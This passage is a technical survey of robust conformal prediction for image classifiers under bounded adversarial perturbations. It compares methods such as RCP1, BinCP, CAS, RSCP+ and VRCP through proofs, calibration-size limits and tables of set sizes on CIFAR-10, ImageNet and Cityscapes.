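Hold the calibration examples and their noise fixed, so that t is a fixed number. For a clean test image x with true label y, let

p(x, y) = P( S(x + v, y) ≤ t )

be the probability, over the test noise alone, that the prediction set contains y. The proof has four steps.

1. The test score and the calibration scores come from the same random process, so they are exchangeable. The ordinary theorem then says that p averages at least 1 − α′ over test images, calibration sets and calibration noise.
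2. Whether S(x + v, y) is at most t is a yes-or-no function of the noisy image. If an adversary moves x by at most r, the probability of a yes is still at least h(p) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).
3. The function h is convex, which means that its slope increases with p. The slope is exp( (r/σ)·Φ⁻¹(p) − (r/σ)²/2 ), and Φ⁻¹(p) grows with p. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average, so coverage under attack is at least h(average of p).
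4. Since h is increasing, this is at least h(1 − α′) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ − r/σ ) = 1 − α.

The published proof of step 3 also covers other kinds of noise. It expresses the worst-case probability as the maximum of a family of straight lines in p, and such a maximum is always convex.

RSCP, CAS and BinCP guarantee that the robust set at the perturbed image contains every label of the ordinary set at the clean image. RCP1 bounds only the average coverage and does not guarantee this containment for any individual image. Like the other sampled methods, RCP1 requires that the adversary not know the test noise.

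The program needs no sampling correction because it never estimates p. It compares one noisy score with t, and the theorem directly bounds the probability of each outcome. The whole error budget α can therefore be used for miscoverage.

Jensen's inequality makes the guarantee conservative. If every image has p = 0.9, a perturbation with r/σ = 0.5 can lower coverage to 78%. If half of the images have p = 1 and the other half p = 0.8, the average is still 0.9, but coverage can fall only to 82%. If p is 1 for 90% of the images and 0 for the rest, coverage cannot fall. RCP1 records only one yes or no per calibration image, which is not enough to distinguish these cases, so its guarantee uses the 78% bound from the first case.

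### How calibration size limits the radius

The raised level quickly approaches 100% as the radius grows. As in ordinary conformal prediction, the threshold is finite only if there are enough calibration examples, here at least 1/α′ − 1.

| r/σ | Coverage guaranteed without raising the level | Level needed for 90% | Calibration examples needed for 90% | Calibration examples needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
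| 0.25 | 85% | 93.7% | 15 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 96.3% | 26 | 62 |
| 1 | 61% | 98.9% | 88 | 244 |
| 1.5 | 41% | 99.7% | 369 | about 1,200 |
| 2 | 24% | 99.95% | about 1,940 | about 7,500 |

This limit explains why the published prediction sets include every label once r/σ is large enough. The CIFAR-10 experiments with a residual network used about 205 calibration images, which limits r/σ to 1.3 at a 90% coverage target. At r/σ = 1, the sets averaged 4.2 labels for σ = 0.25 and 5.3 for σ = 0.5, and at about 1.5 they contained all ten. At a 95% target the limit is 0.94, and the sets already contained all ten labels at r/σ = 1. At 85% the limit is 1.55, and the sets still averaged 6.3 labels at 1.5.

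At a 90% target, the largest allowed r/σ grows slowly with calibration data, from 1.8 with 1,000 examples to 2.4 with 10,000. In BinCP, the limit depends instead on the number of noise samples, and users can draw as many as their compute allows.

Some kinds of noise limit the radius r that can be certified, no matter how much calibration data is available. Under uniform noise on an interval of width 2λ, the raised level for ℓ1 perturbations is 1 − α + r/(2λ). This level must stay below 1, so at a 90% target, r must be less than a tenth of the interval's width.

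Just inside the limit, the threshold depends on one or two extreme scores. With 205 calibration images and r/σ = 1, it is the second largest score. In this setting with σ = 0.25, and so r = 0.25, the average set size had a standard deviation of 0.80 labels between calibration sets, compared with 0.24 at r = 0.06. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, by the same three researchers, has the same requirement on calibration set size for its quick check of a classifier's top label. At a 5% error rate and r/σ = 0.24, 39% of CIFAR-10 images passed the check with 50 calibration examples, 47% with 500 and 48% with 5,000. The standard deviation of this percentage between calibration sets fell from 12 points to 4 and then to 1.4.

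### The price of a single draw

Running RCP1 twice on the same photograph can give two different sets, because each run uses new noise. In experiments on CIFAR-10, RCP1's set sizes varied considerably more from draw to draw than those of BinCP with 150 noisy copies.

The 90% coverage guarantee averages over the noise draws as well as over images and calibration sets. It no longer holds if a user redraws the noise until the prediction set is small, because small sets miss the true label more often than average.

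The guaranteed coverage under attack also varies more between calibration sets than ordinary conformal coverage does. With 200 calibration examples and a 90% target, ordinary conformal coverage has a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. RCP1's clean coverage at r/σ = 0.5 has a smaller standard deviation, about 1.3 points, because it is close to 96%. But the slope of h at that level is about 2.2, so the guaranteed coverage under attack has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points.

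### Set sizes and forward passes

The researchers compared RCP1 with BinCP, which had already given smaller sets than CAS. The table lists average set sizes on CIFAR-10 with HPS, a 90% coverage target and the noise-trained networks of Cohen and colleagues. The number after each method's name is how many times the network runs per image. The last two columns come from *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, which used different calibration draws.

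| σ | r | RCP1, 1 | BinCP, 60 | BinCP, 100 | BinCP, 200 | BinCP, 2,000 | CAS, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.2 | 10 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.3 | 10 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

One run of RCP1 gives sets as small as roughly 100 runs of BinCP when r/σ is near 0.5, and matches fewer runs when r/σ is near 1. At r = 0.06 and σ = 0.25, RCP1's sets had about 2.1 labels, the same as BinCP's with 200 runs. At r = 0.25, with the better σ for each method, BinCP with 2,000 runs gives sets about a third smaller than RCP1's. APS gave larger sets than HPS at small radii (2.98 labels against 2.70 at r = 0.06), but the difference disappeared by r = 0.5.

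Coverage on clean CIFAR-10 images closely followed the raised level. At σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the formula gives 96.3%, and measured coverage was 96.6%. The researchers also attacked the version with an unraised threshold and found that its coverage fell more slowly than that of ordinary conformal prediction. They call the theoretical lower limit very conservative because it assumes the worst possible score function.

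On ImageNet with a residual network and σ = 0.5, RCP1's sets were similar in size to those of BinCP with 64 to 128 runs per image.

| r | Average set size | Sets with at most 10 labels | Clean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 18 | 56% | 93.6% |
| 0.25 | 34 | 43% | 96.4% |
| 0.50 | 98 | 25% | 98.9% |
| 0.75 | 275 | 12% | 99.8% |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 0% | 100% |

The researchers report the share of small sets because an average can mislead when there are 1,000 classes. For example, a method that returns one label for half of the images and every label for the rest averages about 500 labels, but it is more useful than one that always returns 100. The trivial sets at r = 1 imply a calibration set of fewer than about 1,940 images, which is hard to reconcile with the stated design, where a tenth of 50,000 images would give 5,000.

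The saving in time matters most for large networks. The second set of experiments used a diffusion model to remove the noise from each image and a vision transformer to classify the result. For ImageNet, the diffusion model has 552 million parameters and the transformer has 305 million. On one H100 graphics card, 5,000 images took 2 minutes 46 seconds with one run per image and nearly six hours with 128.

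This pipeline also allowed a comparison with two methods that need one run per image but no noise, one from Massena and colleagues and the other from *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*. Both work at radii of around 0.02, about a tenth of the usual radii for smoothing. RCP1 gave smaller sets on CIFAR-10 at 90% and 95% coverage targets. The comparison does not show how much of this difference is due to the method and how much to the classifier, because RCP1 used a large vision transformer, while the other two methods need access to the network's internals, which limits the choice of network.

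### Regression and risk control

The proof of RCP1 uses only the event that the set covers the true answer, so it applies unchanged when the answer is a number. If the score is |y − f(x + v)|, the distance between the true value and the network's prediction on one noisy copy, the prediction set is the interval f(x̃ + v) ± t. For normally distributed errors and a 90% target, raising the coverage level makes the interval about 27% wider at r/σ = 0.5 and 54% wider at r/σ = 1. Using RSCP or CAS would first require mapping these errors to the range from 0 to 1. The published experiments cover classification and image segmentation, so RCP1's performance on real regression data is an open question.

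Conformal risk control (Angelopoulos et al., 2022) extends the coverage guarantee to other kinds of error. It sets a parameter λ so that the expected loss on a new example is at most α, for any bounded loss that falls as λ rises. If losses lie between 0 and 1, it chooses the smallest λ for which (sum of the n calibration losses + 1) / (n + 1) is at most α. Coverage is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

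The robust version computes each loss on one noisy copy and calibrates at the stricter level Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ ). The worst-case loss under attack is a concave function of the clean loss, so Jensen's inequality again applies in the required direction. The bound for functions with values between 0 and 1 replaces the bound for binary outcomes.

One experiment applied this procedure to Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, where the task was to mask every pixel that might belong to a pedestrian or a car. The loss was the share of the object's pixels that the mask left out, with a tolerance of 15%. For r = 0.06 and σ = 0.25, the stricter level is about 10%. With 100 calibration images, the robust masks left out 11% of pedestrian pixels and 8% of car pixels on average. Making the masks robust enlarged the pedestrian masks from 19% to 25% of the image, although pedestrians occupy only 1.6% of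 it. These figures come from a single run.

### What several draws could add

Drawing more noise samples at calibration time can recover the tightness lost through Jensen's inequality. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proves a version of this for yes-or-no losses, in which the network runs on many noisy copies of each calibration example, and each example's worst-case loss is bounded separately before the bounds are averaged. Each test decision still uses one noisy copy. Applied to prediction sets, this method would distinguish images with p = 1 from images with p = 0.8. It would also lower the minimum n, which would depend on α instead of α′ and be about ten at a 90% target.

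This version estimates probabilities, so it must correct for sampling error. Searching for the best λ and validating it on the same noise would invalidate the confidence limits, so the program picks a candidate with one batch of noise and checks it with a fresh one. If the check fails, the program certifies no λ.

The gain grows with the radius. In the ImageNet test with a denoiser and a vision transformer (σ = 0.5, α = 0.05), the quick check approved these shares of images:

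| r | One draw per calibration image | 20,000 draws per calibration image | Full smoothing, 10,000 runs per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 58.6% | 63.6% | 79.0% |
| 0.50 | 37.5% | 49.8% | 68.4% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 38.9% | 59.8% |

With 400 calibration images, the single-draw version cannot certify anything at r = 0.75, where it would need about 1,200. The more compute-intensive calibration takes about eight million network runs, which are needed only once, but it brought no improvement at r = 0.06.

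Extra draws at test time are less helpful. Suppose the procedure averages the scores of m noisy copies of each image, in both calibration and testing, and treats the average as a single score. The adversary shifts all m copies by the same δ, so the combined shift has length √m·‖δ‖₂ and the raised level becomes Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + √m·r/σ ). Four copies at r/σ = 0.5 require the same level as one copy at r/σ = 1. This bound is the best possible in general, because a score that rises linearly along δ attains it. Averaging reduces the noise in the score, so the same shift is more likely to push it over a threshold.

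The program could reduce the randomness by majority vote, building m single-draw sets and keeping each label that appears in more than half of them. If each set misses the true label with probability at most α under attack, the expected share of sets that miss it is at most α, so the probability that at least half of them miss it is at most 2α for any m. For 90% coverage, each set therefore needs a 95% target, which raises the calibration level at r/σ = 0.5 from 96.3% to 98.4%.

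## What the guarantee covers and how the methods compare

A prediction set with certified 90% coverage at r = 0.125 contains the true label with probability at least 90%, even if an attacker has moved the image by up to 0.125. This probability is an average over test images, calibration sets, and any noise the program samples.

### An average over images, calibration sets and noise

A method can meet a 90% guarantee on ten equally common classes by always covering nine of them and never covering the tenth. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* measured how uneven coverage is on slices of CIFAR-10. Each slice holds the images whose projection onto a random direction falls between two values, and the paper recorded the lowest coverage among slices of at least 200 images. Smoothing the HPS score improved this worst-slice coverage. BinCP's yes-or-no scores left the average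 worst-slice coverage unchanged and made it slightly less variable. Adding robustness raised it again, because the larger sets cover more images of every kind. These improvements were measured on one data set and are not guaranteed.

The average coverage also holds only if the attacker perturbs images without choosing which ones arrive. BinCP's sets at r = 0.12 and σ = 0.25 contain the true label for about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so someone who can see the sets and submit any photograph would need to try about twenty unperturbed photographs to find one whose set misses the true label.

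A user who calibrates once may want a guarantee that holds for most calibration sets, not just on average over them. A slightly higher rank for the threshold provides this. With 1,000 calibration examples, taking the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st gives ordinary conformal prediction at least 90% coverage on 95% of calibration draws. With 200 examples, the rank must rise from 181 to 188, which corresponds to a target of about 93.5%. The same guarantee holds for exact RSCP, because its robust set contains every label of the ordinary set at the clean image.

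The program must draw its noise after the attacker has acted, so it should not use the same random seed every time. Repeated submissions are a subtler problem, because if a perturbed image has a 90% chance of coverage on each noise draw, the chance of at least one miss in ten submissions is 65%.

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* states that RCP1's coverage on clean inputs holds even for a fixed draw of all the noise vectors. This is too strong, because an unlucky vector at the test point could push almost every image across a decision boundary, and coverage given that vector would be close to zero. The robust coverage theorem still holds, because its proof needs only coverage averaged over the noise.

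### A lower limit only

The guarantee sets a lower bound on coverage but no upper bound. At a 90% target and σ = 0.25, BinCP covered 94.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images at r = 0.06 and 98.9% at r = 0.5. A user who assumes that actual coverage equals the target will overestimate how often the sets are wrong on clean data.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how many wrong labels a set contains. A set containing both "stop" and "speed limit 50" counts as a success if either is true, and an attacker may only need to produce such sets. If a system sends every image whose set has several labels to a human reviewer, an attacker can overwhelm the reviewers by enlarging the sets, without reducing coverage.

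The smoothing bound limits this attack. A perturbation of length r can raise a wrong label's pass probability by at most r/σ on the Φ⁻¹ scale, so any label in the BinCP set at the perturbed image is also in the set that BinCP would return at the clean image for radius 2r. At σ = 0.25, the published average size of the clean set is 1.95 labels at r = 0.12 and 2.39 at r = 0.25. Apart from sampling error, an attacker with a budget of 0.12 therefore cannot raise the average above about 2.4. This containment does not hold for RCP1, but the same bound applies to each label's probability of entering its set, so at the same σ and r its average could rise from 2.65 labels to at most about 4.4.

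### How small the radius is

If an attacker spreads a perturbation of norm 0.125 evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image, scaled from 0 to 1, each value changes by 0.125/√3072 ≈ 0.0023, or about 0.6 of a grey level in an 8-bit file. A real file stores whole levels, so the attacker could instead change 1,016 values by one level each, or a single value by about 32 levels. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, an evenly spread perturbation of norm 0.25 changes each value by only 0.16 of a level.

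Many harmless changes exceed these limits. Brightening a CIFAR image by one grey level changes it by a norm of 0.22, which is more than 0.125. The certificate therefore covers faint, carefully computed changes but not a sticker on a road sign, a different camera or dimmer light.

The user must assume a perturbation radius r, and the guaranteed coverage falls quickly if the attacker exceeds it. If RCP1 is calibrated for 90% coverage at r = 0.125 with σ = 0.25, its theorem guarantees 78% coverage for perturbations of norm 0.25 but only 41% for norm 0.5. Actual coverage may be much higher, since these figures are for the worst possible score function.

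For most smoothing methods, changing the assumed radius later takes little computation. RSCP shifts its threshold by a different amount, BinCP lowers p by a different amount, and RCP1 uses a different rank from the same sorted scores, all without running the network on the calibration images again. Changing σ does require rerunning it, ideally with a network trained at the new noise level.

### Calibration data that nobody has altered

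The theorems assume that the calibration examples are clean and exchangeable with the clean version of the test input. Zargarbashi and colleagues also consider an attacker who alters up to k calibration examples so that the threshold is too low and the sets miss more true labels. Corrupted training data can enlarge the sets, but the guarantee still holds.

However an attacker alters k calibration scores, the quantile moves by at most k places in the sorted list, so the user can defend against the attack by taking a threshold k ranks higher. With 1,000 calibration examples and ten altered ones, this adds one percentage point of coverage. Zargarbashi and colleagues refine this defence by computing the highest threshold consistent with k alterations when each altered image has moved by at most a given radius, or when the attacker has changed k labels. Both versions are integer programs (optimisation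 problems in which some variables must be whole numbers), and either can be combined with the defence against perturbed test inputs.

Graph data can violate the assumption even if the attacker never touches the calibration set. In a citation network, the classifier computes each paper's score partly from the papers linked to it, so papers added after training can change the scores of calibration papers. An attacker who controls the new papers can partly control these changes. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* leaves this case to future work, along with the connection between bounded perturbations and gradual changes in the data.

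### The smoothing methods side by side

The table lists results on CIFAR-10 for the HPS score, a 90% coverage target and σ = 0.25. N is the number of noisy copies per image. The labelled images include the 500 that PTT uses for ranking. All rows use the noise-trained residual networks of Cohen and colleagues.

| Method | Quantity bounded | Where sampling error enters | N | r | Labelled images | Average set size |
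|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP | mean score | clean and perturbed test scores, no correction | 256 | 0.125 | about 5,000 | 2.11 |
| RSCP+ | mean score | the same two scores, with an allowance for each | 256 | 0.125 | about 5,000 | 10 |
| RSCP+ with PTT | mean of the reshaped score | as for RSCP+ | 256 | 0.125 | about 5,000 | 2.29 |
| RSCP+ with PTT | mean of the reshaped score | as for RSCP+ | 2,048 | 0.125 | about 5,000 | 1.87 |
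| CAS | whole distribution of scores | calibration bounds and test scores | 2,000 | 0.12 | 100–250 | 2.18 |
| BinCP | pass probability | the requirement p and the test pass counts | 200 | 0.12 | about 205 | 2.3 |
| BinCP | pass probability | the requirement p and the test pass counts | 2,000 | 0.12 | 100–250 | 1.95 |
| RCP1 | probability of coverage | nowhere | 1 | 0.12 | about 205 | 2.65 |

The RSCP, RSCP+ and PTT figures come from Yan and colleagues. The figures for CAS and BinCP with 2,000 copies come from *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, and those in the other two rows come from *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*.

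RSCP's 2.11 does not belong in a ranking with the rest, because it comes without a finite-sample guarantee and from attacked images.

The two BinCP rows and the two PTT rows are surprisingly close. With 200 to 256 noisy copies, both methods return about 2.3 labels. With about 2,000, PTT returns 1.87 and BinCP 1.95, although PTT's radius is slightly larger. The results are also close at r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, where PTT with the Bernstein bound returned 3.27 labels from 256 copies and BinCP returned about 3.5 from 200. In the only direct test, BinCP gave smaller sets, but PTT had about 380 labelled images in that test instead of thousands.

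The main difference between these two methods is therefore probably how many labelled examples they need and how they behave when labels are scarce. BinCP reaches these set sizes with about 200 labelled examples, while PTT uses 500 for ranking alone. The published CIFAR-10 set sizes give no reason to prefer BinCP for a user with thousands of spare labels. The methods are harder to compare on ImageNet because their published results use different coverage targets and numbers of calibration images.

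The CAS, BinCP and RCP1 papers come closest to sharing a benchmark, since they use the same networks, score, target and radii, and similar calibration sets. At r = 0.12 and σ = 0.25, clean coverage was 96.0% for CAS, 95.0% for BinCP with 2,000 copies and 96.1% for RCP1. BinCP exceeds the target by the least and has the smallest sets. RCP1 has about the same clean coverage as CAS, but its sets are a fifth larger, probably because a score from one noisy copy separates plausible from implausible labels less well than an average over 2,000.

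Even CAS, BinCP and RCP1 differ in what they guarantee, since RCP1 lacks the label-by-label protection of the other two. In the table's setting, RCP1's average set size has a standard deviation of 0.31 labels across calibration sets.

### Verifying the network instead of smoothing it

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* introduces VRCP, which uses a neural network verifier instead of random noise. The verifier follows a whole region of inputs through the network layer by layer and computes guaranteed limits on each output. For all images within r of a given image, for example, the limits on the probability of "cat" might be 0.31 and 0.66. The limits are always valid but usually wider than necessary, because computing exact ones takes too long for all but small networks.

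As in CAS, the program can bound either the test scores or the calibration scores. Bounding the test scores gives slightly smaller sets and lets the user change r for each test image. Bounding the calibration scores requires only one ordinary run of the network per test image, but changing r requires verifying the calibration set again.

The experiments used 4,500 calibration images, a 90% coverage target, PGD attacks, and radii of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on the other datasets. The PTT figures come from the test that redrew the holdout set for each split.

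| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of ordinary sets under attack | 87.8% | 89.0% | 88.6% |
| Size of ordinary sets | 1.7 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| Size with RSCP+ and PTT | 8.4 | 26.4 | 90.6 |
| Size with VRCP, test scores bounded | 4.5 | 22.5 | 72.5 |
| Size with VRCP, calibration scores bounded | 5.0 | 23.7 | 77.8 |

VRCP beat the smoothing method on every data set and varied far less between splits. However, the comparison favours VRCP because the networks trained on randomly cropped and mirrored photographs, apparently without the noise that smoothing methods need. The attacks were also weak, since at these radii the ordinary prediction sets lost only one or two percentage points of coverage.

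Smoothing looks much better with a noise-trained network. On CIFAR-10, VRCP's sets averaged 4.45 labels at r = 0.03, while BinCP's averaged 1.48 at r = 0.06 and 4.29 at r = 0.75, which is 25 times VRCP's radius. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* gives the radius for VRCP's result as 0.02, but VRCP's own table gives 0.03. Part of the gap comes from the use of different networks, but this is a limitation of VRCP, because its verifier needs a network small enough to analyse. The verifier took about 0.5 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.09 for the smoothed scores, and 7.2 seconds on a larger CIFAR-100 network.

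VRCP also handles other ways of measuring a perturbation, such as the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, its CIFAR-10 sets averaged 2.26 labels. Gaussian smoothing can cover this case too. If no value changes by more than 0.001, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is at most 0.001 × √3072 ≈ 0.055, so BinCP's sets for r = 0.06, which average 1.48 labels, are also valid. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level, which is smaller than the smallest change possible in an 8-bit image.

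The case for verification is stronger in regression. The VRCP experiments used the starting positions of simulated agents and landmarks to predict the total reward the agents would collect over five steps. In one of the three games, perturbations of up to 0.04 in each input reduced the coverage of ordinary intervals from the 90% target to 74.5%. VRCP with bounded calibration scores achieved 96.6% coverage, with intervals about 1.6 times as long (0.81 against 0.49).

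### Networks with a built-in limit

Massena and colleagues avoid both noise and verifiers by constraining each layer of the network so that it cannot increase the distance between two inputs. The whole network then cannot increase it either, which limits how much the score can rise. This limit replaces r/σ in Gendler and colleagues' theorem, which holds for any score with a known maximum rise. The network runs once per image, and there is no sampling error. The guarantee also holds against an attacker who knows everything about the procedure, because there is no noise to keep secret.

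The constraint also restricts what the network can learn. To separate two similar classes sharply, its output must change quickly between them. Multiplying the outputs by ten sharpens the scores but also multiplies the allowance for an attack by ten. RCP1 can use a large pretrained vision transformer, which may explain why it gave smaller sets than these networks on CIFAR-10 at radii around 0.02.

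### Adding rules to the classifier

COLEP, a 2024 method by Kang and colleagues, keeps the smoothing bound but changes the scores that enter it. It adds models to the main classifier that recognise features of the image, such as the shape of a road sign. A reasoning component then adjusts the label probabilities using rules, such as that a stop sign has eight sides. An attacker trying to remove "stop" from the set must therefore mislead the shape model as well as the main classifier.

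This approach can be combined with any of the methods in the table by using the adjusted probabilities as the base score. It needs useful rules and labelled features, which exist for road signs but not for every data set. A fair comparison of set sizes would also have to account for the extra models' training data and network runs.

### Covering most perturbations instead of all

Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, weaken the requirement. Their sets only have to cover the true label for most perturbations drawn at random from within the allowed radius. According to *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, the method first finds a high quantile of each calibration example's scores over random perturbations, then takes the usual conformal quantile of those values. BinCP instead takes its first quantile over smoothing noise.

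A calculation with a smoothed half-space score shows how much protection is lost under the weaker requirement. Suppose a label has a pass probability of 90% and r/σ = 0.5. The worst perturbation, straight towards the boundary, reduces the probability to 78%. In 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation of the same length typically has a component towards or away from the boundary of only about 1/55 of its length, so the probability stays between about 89.8% and 90.2%. Covering random perturbations therefore requires almost no extra margin here. They are a reasonable model of sensor noise or compression errors, but covering them does not protect against an attacker who computes the worst direction.
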